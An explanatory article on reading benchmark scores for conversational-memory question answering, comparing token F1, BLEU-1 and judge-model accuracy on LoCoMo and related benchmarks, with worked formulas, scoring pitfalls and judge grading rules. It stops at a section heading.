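# How to read model-judged accuracy scores for question answering, and how they relate to F1 and BLEU

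## Why do benchmarks report a judged score next to F1 and BLEU?

In open-ended question answering, a system answers questions in free text. A benchmark pairs each question with a reference answer, or gold answer, and scores the system by comparing its answer with the reference. Many papers report this comparison as three numbers. Two of them, token F1 and BLEU-1, are lexical metrics, which depend only on the words the two answers share. The third, judged accuracy, comes from a judge model, a language model that reads the question and both answers, then labels the system's answer correct or wrong.

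*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical set of scores for Mem0, software that extracts facts from conversations and stores them so that a chatbot can use them later. On the "single hop" questions of the LoCoMo benchmark, the software scored 38.72 on F1, 27.13 on BLEU-1 and 67.13 ± 0.65 on judged accuracy. F1 measures how well the words of each answer match the reference answer, averaged over questions, and it falls when the answer has extra words or lacks words from the reference. BLEU-1 is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, with a deduction for answers shorter than the reference. Judged accuracy is the percentage of answers that the judge labelled correct, averaged over ten runs, and the ± gives the spread between runs.

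All three scores run from 0 to 100, but only judged accuracy is the share of answers marked correct. Mem0's F1 of 38.72 does not mean that it got 39% of the questions right. A system that answered every question correctly in long sentences could have a lower F1, and one that reproduced most of each reference answer but got the key word wrong could have a higher one. The 28-point gap between F1 and judged accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the judge was lenient or that F1 was harsh.

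### What LoCoMo contains

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo to test whether models can keep track of very long conversations. Language-model agents, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, wrote the dialogues, and human annotators checked and edited them for consistency. The question-answering part that memory papers use has ten conversations. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 588 turns over 27 sessions and about 199 questions per conversation. The reference answers are often very short. For example, the reference answer to "When did Caroline go to the LGBTQ support group?" is "7 May 2023".

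*MemCoRe* (2026) lists 1,986 questions, of which 446 are "adversarial", meaning the right response is to recognise that the conversation gives no answer. Chhikara and colleagues left these out because the dataset has no reference answers for them, and later papers commonly do the same. That leaves 1,540 questions, so each question accounts for about 0.06 points of overall judged accuracy. The answer key also has mistakes, in 6.4% of cases according to Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo*.

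The category names are less reliable than the totals. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) found that the order in which the LoCoMo paper describes its categories does not match the category numbers in the released code, and *Knowing What is Missing* (2025) warned that existing papers had mixed the names up. Mem0's table is one of the affected ones:

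| Number in the code | Questions | Name in the code | Name that fits Mem0's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | Multi-hop | Single hop |
| 2 | 321 | Temporal | Temporal |
| 3 | 96 | Open-domain | Multi-hop |
| 4 | 841 | Single-hop | Open domain |
| 5 | 446 | Adversarial | (left out) |

The last column follows from Mem0's overall score. Mem0's four judged accuracies, weighted by these question counts, average to 66.88, exactly the overall score in the same paper. If the category names meant what they mean in the code, the average would be 62.14. The "single hop" row above therefore almost certainly covers the 282 questions that the code calls multi-hop, where the answer has to combine facts from different parts of the conversation. *MemReranker* (2026) uses the same names as Mem0, while other papers follow the code, so comparing "single-hop" scores across papers requires checking the question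 counts first.

### Where the three metrics came from

IBM researchers published BLEU, the oldest of the three measures, in 2002 to score machine translation. A translation and its human reference cover the same content at about the same length, so shared words are a fair sign of quality. BLEU-1 is the version that compares only single words, not longer runs of words.

Token F1 became widely used with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016. *Twists and Turns* (2026), a memory benchmark, still credits the metric to SQuAD. Each SQuAD answer is a span of words that the system copies from a passage. A system that finds the right place may still copy one word too many or too few, and F1 gives that answer partial credit.

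Neither F1 nor BLEU was designed for answers that a system writes in its own words. Researchers used BLEU for such answers anyway, and in 2025 Chhikara and colleagues described F1 and BLEU-1 as the measures that conversational AI research had mostly relied on. LoCoMo originally used token F1, as *Synthius-Mem* (2026) notes. This worked tolerably while systems answered in a few words, but chatbots answer in full sentences, and researchers began using judge models to grade those.

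### Reasons for printing all three

The case for the judge is that it can recognise a paraphrase. Wu and colleagues scored three possible answers to the question about Caroline:

| Answer | Correct? | F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023. | Yes | 37.5 | 23.1 |
| May 7, 2023 | Yes | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| 8 May 2023 | No | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The wrong date scores higher than the correct sentence on both F1 and BLEU. A judge that compares the meaning of the three answers should not make that mistake.

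Wordiness can change F1 by more than the differences between systems do. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gave the same answering model the whole conversation each time and changed only the prompt that told it how to answer. With three different prompts, the average LoCoMo F1 was 18.7, 36.1 and 52.9. The paper attributes the whole difference to wordiness. Even if some of it came from better answers, 34 points is more than the gap between most of the systems that people use F1 to compare. *REMem* (2026) also provides some direct evidence in the judge's favour. On 100 LoCoMo answers, it found that the judge's scores followed human grades much more closely than F1 or BLEU did.

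One reason to keep F1 and BLEU-1 is that both take a few lines of code and almost no computing time, and the same code always gives the same score for the same answers. A judge needs a model call for every answer. The procedure that Chhikara and colleagues describe, ten runs over 1,540 questions, takes 15,400 calls for each system.

Lexical metrics also don't depend on any company's model. *MemMachine* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as its judge, *Synthius-Mem* used GPT-4.1-mini, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini. All three papers report judged accuracy on LoCoMo, but their scores come from different models, and a company can change or withdraw a model at any time. F1 scores can still differ between papers because of small choices, such as how to treat punctuation.

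F1 and BLEU also make it possible to compare new results with those from older papers that did not use a judge. The first five rows of Mem0's table are previously published results with F1 and BLEU-1 scores but no judged accuracy. For one of the five, a system called A-Mem, Chhikara and colleagues reran the software to get judged scores. The rerun's F1 on "single hop" questions was 20.76, compared with the published 27.02. This gap showed that the rerun had not reproduced the original result, which a judged score alone could not have shown.

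These reasons support keeping at least one lexical metric. They give less support for keeping both F1 and BLEU-1, since both count the words an answer shares with the reference answer. Benchmarks still report BLEU-1 mainly because earlier results tables include it.

### Which number should count most?

Researchers who report a judged score next to F1 and BLEU disagree about which metric to believe, mostly because they differ on how far to trust the judge. None of the four positions below depends on word overlap being a good measure of correctness.

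Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues (2026) use a judged score as their primary metric in their paper on *Mem++*, a memory system that stores documents whole instead of extracting facts from them. They chose it because F1 and BLEU-1 both reward exact wording and can penalise a correct answer that is phrased differently. *MemMachine* also treats the judged score as primary, for much the same reason.

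In the case of Mem++ the choice of metric decides who wins. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the answers, the LoCoMo averages for Mem++ and its rival Nemori were:

| System | Judged accuracy | F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem++ | 81.5 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Nemori | 79.4 | 53.4 | 45.6 |

Most of the F1 deficit comes from temporal questions, where Mem++ scored 41.7 and Nemori 57.7. Yehia and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, because the two systems were level on those questions when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. That seems plausible, but it relies on the judge's marking of the oddly phrased temporal answers as correct.

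Wu and colleagues, who reimplemented twelve memory methods and tested them under the same conditions, use the judge only as a complement. They argue that its verdicts depend on how capable the judge model is and how the prompt is worded, and they give an example of a wrong verdict. In a conversation, a user who teaches astronomy says that the course still counts Pluto as a planet. When asked how the user categorises Pluto in the course, a system answered "planet". The judge marked this incorrect because Pluto is officially a dwarf planet, even though the question was about what the user had said.

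To correct for wordiness, they have a language model cut each answer down to its core before computing F1 and BLEU-1, using the same prompt for all systems. This raised the F1 of a system called Zep from 35.93 to 42.89, while A-Mem's rose only from 26.90 to 27.62. Zep's lead over another system, MemoryOS, grew from 0.2 to 5.5 points. So a good part of the original F1 ranking reflected how each system worded its answers. However, F1 computed this way again depends on a language model and its prompt, and avoiding that dependence was one of the main reasons for keeping F1.

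He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, use F1 as the primary metric. They compared an untrained model with three versions of it, each trained on a different mix of questions. They accept that F1 gives too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, so they added a judge to check whether this had hidden any effect of the training. The judge marked answers from 1 to 5 instead of as correct or wrong. The judge's ordering of the four models did not differ systematically from the F1 ordering, so they kept F1 as the primary metric.

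The rough agreement between the judge and F1 on the order of the four models is not much evidence that the two metrics measure the same thing, because the models' scores were so close. The judge's average marks all fell between 3.22 and 3.39, and the LoCoMo F1 scores between 11.9 and 13.1 on the 100-point scale. F1 was also the main part of the reward in training, so a higher F1 may partly mean that a model had learned to write in a way that raises F1.

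*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) reports no lexical metrics. It tests whether memory systems beat plain search over the raw conversation, using three benchmarks other than LoCoMo. It avoids F1 and BLEU because both are sensitive to wording and can mark down a correct answer that has been rephrased. *Synthius-Mem* rejects F1 on similar grounds and adds that the market has converged on judges. That is an overstatement, because Mem0 and MemMachine, two of the systems it lists as using a judge rather than F1, report both a judged score and F1.

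*Memory Tax* compared its judge's verdicts with human labels and found that they agreed on 95.1% of items in one benchmark and 97.3% in another. The third benchmark is multiple choice, so there is little to judge. The judge was Qwen3.6-27B, a model the team could run on its own machines, so nobody else can change or withdraw it. However, *Memory Tax* doesn't report F1, so readers can't compare its results with an older paper that reports only F1.

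## How are F1 and BLEU-1 computed, and what do they miss?

To compute F1 or BLEU-1, a scoring program splits the system's answer and the reference answer into words and counts how many the two have in common. For a question with one reference answer, as in LoCoMo, both scores then depend on just three numbers:

- m, the number of shared words
- c, the number of words in the system's answer
- r, the number of words in the reference answer

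F1 and BLEU-1 combine these numbers differently, but neither uses any other information about the answers. Word order doesn't affect either score, and "the" counts as much as "Sweden" unless the program removes "the" first.

### Splitting the answers into words

Most programs first normalise both texts, so that a capital letter or a full stop doesn't cost any points. The usual procedure, which became standard with SQuAD, has four steps:

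1. Put everything in lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the articles "a", "an" and "the".
4. Split the text at the spaces.

Small departures from this procedure can change scores. The evaluation script for TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, replaces punctuation with spaces instead of deleting it, according to a copy on Code Climate. Deleting the hyphens in the date "2023-05-07" produces the single word "20230507", which matches no word in "7 May 2023". With spaces instead, the year matches, though "07" and "7" still count as different words.

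LoCoMo's F1 code alters the text more than SQuAD's does before comparing words. The version adapted for the software package *adaptive_memory 0.2.1*, on Docs.rs, also deletes "and" and applies Porter stemming, which cuts off word endings so that "hikes", "hiked" and "hiking" all become "hike". Deleting "and" makes "pottery and chess" the same as "pottery, chess". Stemming occasionally merges words with different meanings, such as "universe" and "university", which both become "univers".

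Other scoring programs normalise text less than LoCoMo's does. Wu and colleagues gave "May 7, 2023" an F1 of 85.7 against the reference "7 May 2023", although both contain the same three words. It gets that score if the comma counts as a fourth word. With LoCoMo's normalisation, it would have scored 100.

### Token F1

After normalising, the program computes F1 as follows:

1. Count the shared words, m. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts, so "Sweden, Sweden, Sweden" shares one word with "Sweden", not three.
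2. Divide m by c to get precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference.
3. Divide m by r to get recall, the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer.
4. Take the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If there are no shared words, F1 is 0.
5. Average the results over all questions. Papers usually multiply by 100.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A system that answered every question by repeating the whole conversation would have recall near 1 and precision near 0. Their ordinary average is about 0.5, but their harmonic mean is close to 0.

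Substituting m/c and m/r into step 4 gives a simpler formula:

F1 = 2m / (c + r)

F1 is therefore twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

Chhikara and colleagues give an invented example of how this can go wrong. The reference is "Alice was born in March" and a system answers "Alice is born in July". They give no scores, so the ones here are calculated from the formula. The texts share "Alice", "born" and "in", so m is 3, and both have five words, so F1 is 6/10, or 0.60. If another system gives the correct answer, "March", it shares one word with the reference, c is 1 and r is 5. Its F1 is 2/6, or 0.33, just over half the wrong answer's score.

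LoCoMo's references are usually short, so the opposite mismatch, a long answer and a short reference, is more common there. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* gives the example of the reference "Sweden" and the answer "The country is Sweden", which has an F1 of 0.40. That is 2/(4 + 1), which counts "the" as a word. A program that deletes articles, as SQuAD's and LoCoMo's do, gets 2/(3 + 1), or 0.50. Deleting articles takes one line of code and raises this score by ten points on the 100-point scale, but the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller because many answers contain no articles.

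Lists bring another choice. Suppose the reference is "hiking, pottery, chess". A program can treat this as one text of three words, or it can split it at the commas, score each item against the best-matching item in the answer and average the three results. The two methods can differ a lot:

| Answer | F1, one text | F1, item by item |
|---|---|---|
| pottery | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| hiking, pottery, chess, climbing, swimming, sewing | 0.67 | 1.00 |

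Scoring item by item penalises missing items more heavily but doesn't penalise extra ones, so a system asked about hobbies could raise its score by listing as many as possible. It therefore helps to check which method each paper used before comparing F1 on questions with multi-part answers.

### BLEU-1

BLEU-1 also starts from precision, m/c, with the same rule for repeated words, which BLEU's inventors called clipping. It has no recall. On its own, precision would reward a system for giving only the one or two words it was surest of, so BLEU multiplies it by a brevity penalty. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, the paper that introduced the A-Mem memory system, give the standard definition, which for single words comes to:

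BLEU-1 = m/c, if c is at least r

BLEU-1 = (m/c) × exp(1 − r/c), if c is less than r

The penalty is mild for an answer slightly shorter than the reference but grows steeply as the answer gets shorter. An answer half as long as the reference has its score multiplied by 0.37, and one a third as long has it multiplied by 0.14.

In the Alice example, "Alice is born in July" is as long as the reference, so it gets no penalty and its BLEU-1 is 3/5, or 0.60, the same as its F1. The correct answer, "March", has a precision of 1, but the penalty of exp(1 − 5) reduces its BLEU-1 to 0.018, so the wrong answer scores about 33 times as high as the right one.

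If we swap the two texts, so that "March" is the reference and "Alice was born in March" is the answer, F1 is still 0.33 because its formula treats both texts alike. BLEU-1 rises from 0.018 to 0.20, so it penalizes answers that are too short much more than answers that are too long. That made sense in translation, where a very short output has usually left something out, but in question answering a very short answer is often the best one. Mem0 prompts the answering model to use fewer than five or six words.

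BLEU was also designed to compare each text with several references. A word counts as shared if any reference contains it, so a correct answer worded differently from one reference can still match another. A benchmark with a single reference per question loses this benefit.

### Why BLEU-1 and not BLEU-4

Translation researchers normally report BLEU-4. It computes precision separately for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, then multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by the brevity penalty. If any precision is zero, the score is zero.

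That makes BLEU-4 useless for very short references. "7 May 2023" has only three words, so even a perfect answer has no four-word run to match. If the reference is "Alice was born in March", the correct answer "Alice's birthday is in March" scores 0 because the longest run they share is "in March". The wrong answer "Alice is born in July" also scores 0.

Programs can avoid the zeros by smoothing, which means adding small amounts to the counts. NLTK, a widely used Python library for processing language, offers several smoothing methods, one of which adds 0.1 by default. But when the texts are only a few words long, the score depends largely on the amount added.

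BLEU-4 makes more sense for longer answers. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used it on DuReader, a Chinese dataset whose reference answers can be whole sentences, like "Qin unified China in ten years, from 230 BC to 221 BC".

Neither BLEU-1 nor F1 checks word order, so "Tom is older than Anna" gets a perfect score on both when the reference is "Anna is older than Tom".

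### Why BLEU-1 adds little to F1

When computed on the same words with a single reference, F1 is never lower than BLEU-1. If the answer is at least as long as the reference, c + r is at most 2c, so 2m/(c + r) is at least m/c. If the answer is shorter, the brevity penalty lowers BLEU-1 faster than the missing words lower F1. Let x be r/c, which is now more than 1. Then F1 is m/c times 2/(1 + x), and BLEU-1 is m/c times exp(1 − x). Since exp(x − 1) is at least x, and x is more than (1 + x)/2, F1 is again at least as high as BLEU-1. Because this holds for every question, F1 averaged over questions is also never lower than BLEU-1 averaged the same way.

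Dividing one formula by the other makes m disappear. The ratio of BLEU-1 to F1 therefore depends only on how long the answer is compared with the reference, and not at all on how many words match:

| Length of the answer | BLEU-1 as a share of F1 |
|---|---|
| Ten times the reference | 55% |
| Twice the reference | 75% |
| Same as the reference | 100% |
| Half the reference | 55% |
| A fifth of the reference | 5% |

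If someone knows a single answer's F1 and the two lengths, BLEU-1 tells them nothing new.

The results for whole systems fit this. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of twelve memory methods on LoCoMo, using the smaller of their two main answering models, BLEU-1 was between 80% and 87% of F1 for eleven of the twelve. The two metrics rank the methods in the same order except for two swaps between neighbours, MemTree with MemoryBank and LightMem with Mem0, and each pair's F1 scores were less than a point apart. A paper that reports wins on both F1 and BLEU-1 is therefore close to reporting one result twice, and this applies to Nemori's lead over Mem++ on both metrics.

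The two metrics diverge when answers are much shorter than the references. Wu and colleagues also tested the methods on LongMemEval, a benchmark of conversations between users and AI assistants. On its questions about users' preferences, Mem0 scored 9.03 on F1 but only 0.04 on BLEU-1. If all the answers had the same length relative to their references, such a small ratio of BLEU-1 to F1 would mean that the references were about eight times as long as the answers. MemoryBank scored 20.67 on F1 and 9.54 on BLEU-1 on the same questions. Its F1 was a little over twice Mem0's, while its BLEU-1 was more than 200 times as high. Most of the BLEU-1 gap must come from the brevity penalty, so it reflects how much the systems wrote more than what they remembered.

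### When a table shows BLEU-1 above F1

BLEU-1 can't exceed F1 when a program computes both from the same words and averages them in the same way. If a table shows a higher BLEU-1, either the two scores were calculated differently or the figures contain an error. Mem0's table has one such case, on questions labelled "multi-hop", where MemoryBank has an F1 of 5.56 and a BLEU-1 of 5.94. *A-MEM* reports the same two figures under "temporal". Its main LoCoMo results have 150 pairs of F1 and BLEU-1 scores, covering six models, five memory methods and five question categories. BLEU-1 is higher in 13 of them.

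One likely cause is that researchers compute the two metrics with different code. EvalScope's *LoCoMo* page describes LoCoMo's own scoring as F1 plus a check for whether the system declines to answer the adversarial questions. This scoring doesn't include BLEU, so researchers who want BLEU-1 must use another program, which may split the text differently. Suppose the reference is "the beach" and the answer is "the park". An F1 program that deletes articles scores this answer 0, while a BLEU-1 program that keeps them scores it 0.50.

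Repeated words can have the same effect. In a copy on Hugging Face, the scoring code for SimpleMem, another memory system, computes F1 from the set of different words in each text and uses a separate function for BLEU. If the reference is "her mother and her sister" and the answer is "her father and her brother", each set has four words and they share two, so F1 is 0.50. BLEU-1 counts "her" twice, so three of the answer's five words match and the score is 0.60.

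Smoothing can also raise BLEU-1. If a program adds 0.1 to the match count when an answer shares no words with the reference, a wrong one-word answer with a one-word reference gets a BLEU-1 of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.

The last common cause is how the scores are averaged. F1 programs score each question and take the mean. The original BLEU, according to NLTK's documentation, adds up the shared words over the whole dataset, divides by the total number of words in the answers, and applies one brevity penalty to the totals, so long answers count for more than short ones. Suppose a test has two questions. On the first, the system answers "Norway" when the reference is "Sweden", and on the second, it reproduces a nine-word reference exactly. The average F1 and average BLEU-1 are both 0.50, but the pooled BLEU-1 is 9/10, or 0.90. The BLEU-1 formula printed by Xu and colleagues also sums over answers,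 though their code may not.

In all 13 cases in *A-MEM*, F1 is below 8. When a system gets so little right, a large part of its score probably comes from words like "the" and "in", and the way the metric treats those words matters more. The gap is also small in 11 of the cases, at less than 1.5 points.

The other two cases look like misprints. Both concern the method ReadAgent with the model Qwen2.5-1.5b:

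| Category | F1 | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 5.31 | 12.24 | 12.63 |
| Adversarial | 5.42 | 27.32 | 27.82 |

ROUGE-L counts shared words only if they appear in the same order, so it should be roughly equal to F1 or lower. Here it agrees with BLEU-1 but not with F1, which suggests that the F1 figures are wrong. The first F1 figure, 5.31, is the same as ReadAgent's temporal F1 with GPT-4o-mini, so it may have been copied by mistake. ReadAgent's rows for two other models also match each other in all ten F1 and BLEU-1 figures, which makes a copying error more plausible.

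### Kinds of error

Lexical metrics can give low scores to correct answers and high scores to wrong ones. The table below gives an example of each main kind of error. The scores are computed after removing punctuation and articles, without stemming. The negation example comes from Yang and colleagues.

| Kind of error | Reference | Answer | Correct? | F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | quit her job | resigned from work | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
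| Format | two years | 2 years | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Extra detail | Sweden | Sweden, where her grandmother still lives | Yes | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Negation | The radiation of wireless routers has an impact on people | The radiation of wireless routers has no impact on people | No | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| One wrong word | Alice was born in March | Alice was born in July | No | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Every wrong answer here scores higher than every correct one. These are deliberately bad cases, so they don't show how often each kind of error happens in a real benchmark.

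**Paraphrase** is the hardest of the five to fix with rules. Stemming helps when two words differ only in their endings, but it can't match "quit" with "resigned". More reference answers per question would help, but someone would have to write them.

**Format** errors are easier to handle because dates and numbers have a limited number of common forms. A program could convert "two" to "2" and put all dates in one style, but the normalisation steps above don't. Researchers can also ask the answering model for the right format. For example, Mem0 prompts it to replace expressions like "last year" with the actual year.

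**Extra detail** lowers precision, whether or not the detail is true. "Sweden, where her grandmother still lives" gets the same F1 whether the grandmother lives in Sweden or Norway. The penalty may sometimes act as a check on made-up facts, but only because they add words. Shortening answers before scoring them, as Wu and colleagues did, removes most of this penalty along with any false details.

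Normalising can't fix the **negation** and **one wrong word** cases, because the wrong answer shares most of its words with the reference. It can even raise the wrong answer's score. The answer about wireless routers has an F1 of 0.90 with the articles left in and 0.94 with them deleted, because "an" was one of the few words that didn't match.

A wrong answer can get more credit in this way when the reference is longer. If the reference is "March" and the answer is "July", both scores are 0. One wrong word in a three-word date still leaves 0.67, and one in the five-word sentence about Alice leaves 0.80. LoCoMo's short references therefore limit the problem, but many of them are dates, and a wrong date can still get partial credit.

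The metrics also don't distinguish the words that answer the question from the rest. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the question is how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China, and the reference is the sentence about ten years quoted above. One answer says that Qin unified China in 221 BC after a war that lasted ten years. A second is the same but stops before the part about the ten years, so it doesn't answer the question. With articles left in, F1 is 0.57 for the first answer and 0.50 for the second, while BLEU-1 is exactly 0.50 for both.

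To address this, Yang and colleagues changed the formulas to give important words more weight. For questions that ask for names, dates or numbers, annotators list the correct ones, and the program counts matches with this list a second time, in both the top and bottom of the precision fraction. For yes-or-no questions, the answer and the references each carry a label such as "yes", "no" or "depends", and the program gives a similar bonus for words shared with references that have the same label as the answer. The adapted metrics followed human grades somewhat more closely on individual questions. But annotators have to label the answer key, and for yes-or-no questions the system also has to label its own answers.

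## How does a judge model decide that an answer is correct?

A judge model applies a grading rule that researchers have written into its prompt. Nearly all such rules count a correct paraphrase as correct, but they differ in how they grade refusals and answers that are partly right, hedge, or add a false detail. Judged accuracy percentages from two papers can therefore measure different things.

### From one answer to a percentage

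On 8 May 2023, Caroline tells her friend Melanie that she went to an LGBTQ support group "yesterday", so LoCoMo's reference answer for the date of her visit is "7 May 2023". Suppose a memory system answers "She went on May 7th, 2023". Under the procedure of Chhikara and colleagues, this answer goes through four steps:

1. A program copies the question, the reference and the system's answer into a prompt template.
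2. The judge model receives the prompt and replies with a label, CORRECT or WRONG.
3. The program finds the label in the reply and turns it into a 1 or a 0.
4. After all 1,540 questions, the program averages the ones and zeros and multiplies by 100.

The judge does not receive the conversation. This saves computation, because a LoCoMo conversation runs to about 26,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models read), but it also means that the judge can check an answer only against the reference. If the system added that Caroline found the group disappointing, the judge could not catch the error, because the reference does not include her description of the group as "so powerful".

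Dates cause a similar problem. The prompt allows relative expressions such as "last Tuesday" if they refer to the same date as the reference. If the judge's input doesn't include the date of the conversation, the judge can't work out which Tuesday that was, so it has to guess unless the answer also gives a date.

The third step can also fail. The prompt first asks for a one-sentence explanation followed by the label, then for just the label in JSON, a structured text format. It also warns that a reply containing both CORRECT and WRONG will break the evaluation script. If a judge explains that the month is CORRECT but the day is WRONG, the program may be unable to read the verdict, even if it is sensible. The score then depends on whether the program retries, skips the question or counts the answer as wrong.

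Other prompts avoid this by allowing only a very short reply. The judge in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, returns a single letter. The prompt in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) instead requires step-by-step reasoning before the grade, under fixed headings that help a program find each part.

### What the Mem0 prompt asks for

Chhikara and colleagues adapted their prompt from one written for MemGPT, an earlier memory system. In its example, a user asks what they got on their last trip to Hawaii, and the reference answer is "A shell necklace". Its instructions are to grade generously and accept a longer answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". The rule is narrower for questions about time, where the answer must refer to the same date or period as the reference but can use any format.

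Taken literally, the topic rule would accept many wrong answers, such as "a coral bracelet" for "a shell necklace", or "a dog" for "a cat" if the question is about someone's pet. The judge evidently applied the rule more strictly, since most answers at least touch on the topic of their question, yet it rejected about a third of Mem0's answers and 27% of those from a model given the whole conversation. Some of these will have been refusals or wrong dates, but probably not all. The judge model has to set its own threshold for how close an answer must be, and another model may set a different one.

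Chhikara and colleagues write that the judge behind their score, J, assesses factual accuracy, relevance, completeness and contextual appropriateness, but the prompt names none of these and asks for only one label. The topic rule is the closest it comes to a test of relevance. The judge can assess factual accuracy only by comparing the answer with the reference, and it can't assess whether an answer suits a conversation it hasn't read. The prompt supports completeness least, because the instruction to be generous encourages the judge to accept incomplete answers.

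The paper also takes Mem0's J of 72.93 on one question category as a sign of "robust coherence", but the prompt doesn't mention coherence either. The score means only that the judge found about 73% of the answers close enough to the reference.

Later papers have changed the wording of the prompt. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training memory systems, follows the judging protocol of earlier work but uses a shorter prompt. Under this prompt, the judge accepts an answer that "touches on the same topic/date as the gold", and there is no longer a separate, narrower rule for dates. The paper describes the judge as lenient about formatting and length but doesn't mention the topic rule in that description, so someone who read only the description would expect a stricter judge than the prompt defines.

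### Other grading rules

**LongMemEval** has several prompts instead of one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LongMemEval*, have the judge answer "yes" or "no" under instructions that depend on the type of question:

- For most questions, the answer must contain the reference or be equivalent to it. An answer with only part of the required information gets a "no".
- For questions about time, the judge forgives a number that is off by one, such as 19 days when the reference is 18.
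- For facts that have changed, an answer may include the old information as long as it gives the updated answer.
- For preferences, the reference describes a good reply, for example one that suggests accessories compatible with the user's Sony camera. The reply doesn't have to cover every point.

These rules are mostly stricter than Mem0's, but they still accept some wrong answers. For example, the off-by-one rule also covers weeks and months. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many months have passed since a museum visit. The reference answer is five, so "four" and "six" would also pass.

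Under the general prompt, an answer also passes if it contains all the intermediate steps needed to reach the reference. For example, if the question is how many musical instruments a user owns and the reference is four, a reply can pass by listing all four without giving a total. Read literally, the rule would also pass a reply that lists all four but gives the total as five. The prompts don't mention hedging or added false details, so an answer with either could still pass if it contains the reference.

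The judge normally marks a refusal "no", but 30 of the 500 questions rest on a false premise, and the right response to those is to point that out. For example, one asks how many fish are in the user's 30-gallon tank, when the user has never mentioned having a tank that size. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to deliberately ambiguous questions, counting a request for clarification as correct and a committed answer as incorrect.

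**SimpleQA**, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, has three grades. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, define them as follows:

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Correct | The answer fully contains the reference and doesn't contradict it |
| Incorrect | The answer contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge |
| Not attempted | The answer doesn't fully give the reference, but doesn't contradict it |

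Hedging alone doesn't change an answer's grade. *SealQA* (2025), which uses a version of the SimpleQA grading prompt, includes an example about the names of Barack Obama's children, where an answer that gives Malia and Sasha but adds "I'm not sure" is correct. A wrong claim still makes an answer incorrect, even if the claim is hedged. On a question about which Dutch player scored in a football match, an answer that names the right player but adds that another may have scored too is incorrect.

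It is less clear how to grade partly right answers. By the definitions above, "Malia" alone should count as not attempted, since it leaves out one daughter but contradicts nothing. But *SimpleVQA* (2025), an image benchmark whose prompt follows the same pattern, lists "Malia" among its incorrect answers.

The third grade separates refusals from mistakes. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. Of the questions it attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o about 38%. With only two labels, the scores would not show that Claude was more accurate on the questions it attempted. On LoCoMo, most papers leave out the unanswerable questions and count a refusal as wrong, so guessing can't lower a system's score.

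SimpleQA combines the two percentages into their harmonic mean, which *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls the "F1-score". This score is calculated entirely from the judge's verdicts, unlike token F1, which measures word overlap.

Papers that use the same three labels can apply different rules. *Cortex* counts an answer as incorrect if it is incomplete or adds a false claim. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accepts an answer that matches, implies or "covers" the reference, and has the judge ignore any explanation around it. An answer that gave the reference but added a false claim would probably be marked correct under this rule and incorrect under the one in *Cortex*.

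**Humanity's Last Exam**, a benchmark of expert-level questions, uses a judge that extracts the final answer from a response and compares only that with the reference. Hedges and false details elsewhere in the response are therefore usually left out of the comparison. A refusal contains no final answer to extract, so it can't match the reference.

**Memora** breaks each question into smaller checks. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built this benchmark to test whether memory systems stop using outdated information. Each question has "presence" criteria, which list what the answer must include, and can have "forgetting" criteria, which list outdated facts that it must leave out. Three judge models from different companies answer yes or no for each criterion, and the majority decides. The score for a question is:

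score = P − w × (1 − F), or 0 if this is negative

P is the share of presence criteria that the answer meets, F is the share of forgetting criteria it meets, and w is the share of the question's criteria that are forgetting criteria. A partly right answer gets partial credit, but loses some of it if it also repeats outdated information. A refusal meets every forgetting criterion but still scores 0, because F can only reduce the penalty.

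This penalty can change which system wins. When Uddin and colleagues counted only the presence criteria, MemoryOS beat Nemori by 112.8 to 105.4 out of 300 on conversations covering a month. With the penalty applied to the same answers, Nemori led by about 90 to 84. LongMemEval's rule for updated facts would not have penalized the outdated information.

Partial credit also changes what an average means. Yehia and colleagues report an "LLM-judge score" for Mem++ on both LoCoMo and OrgMemBench, a benchmark of company documents. On LoCoMo, the score of 81.5 is the percentage of answers that the judge accepted. On OrgMemBench, the judge grades 247 points across 73 questions, and the score of 57.6 is the average credit per question, which a system could get without answering any question completely.

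### One question under four rules

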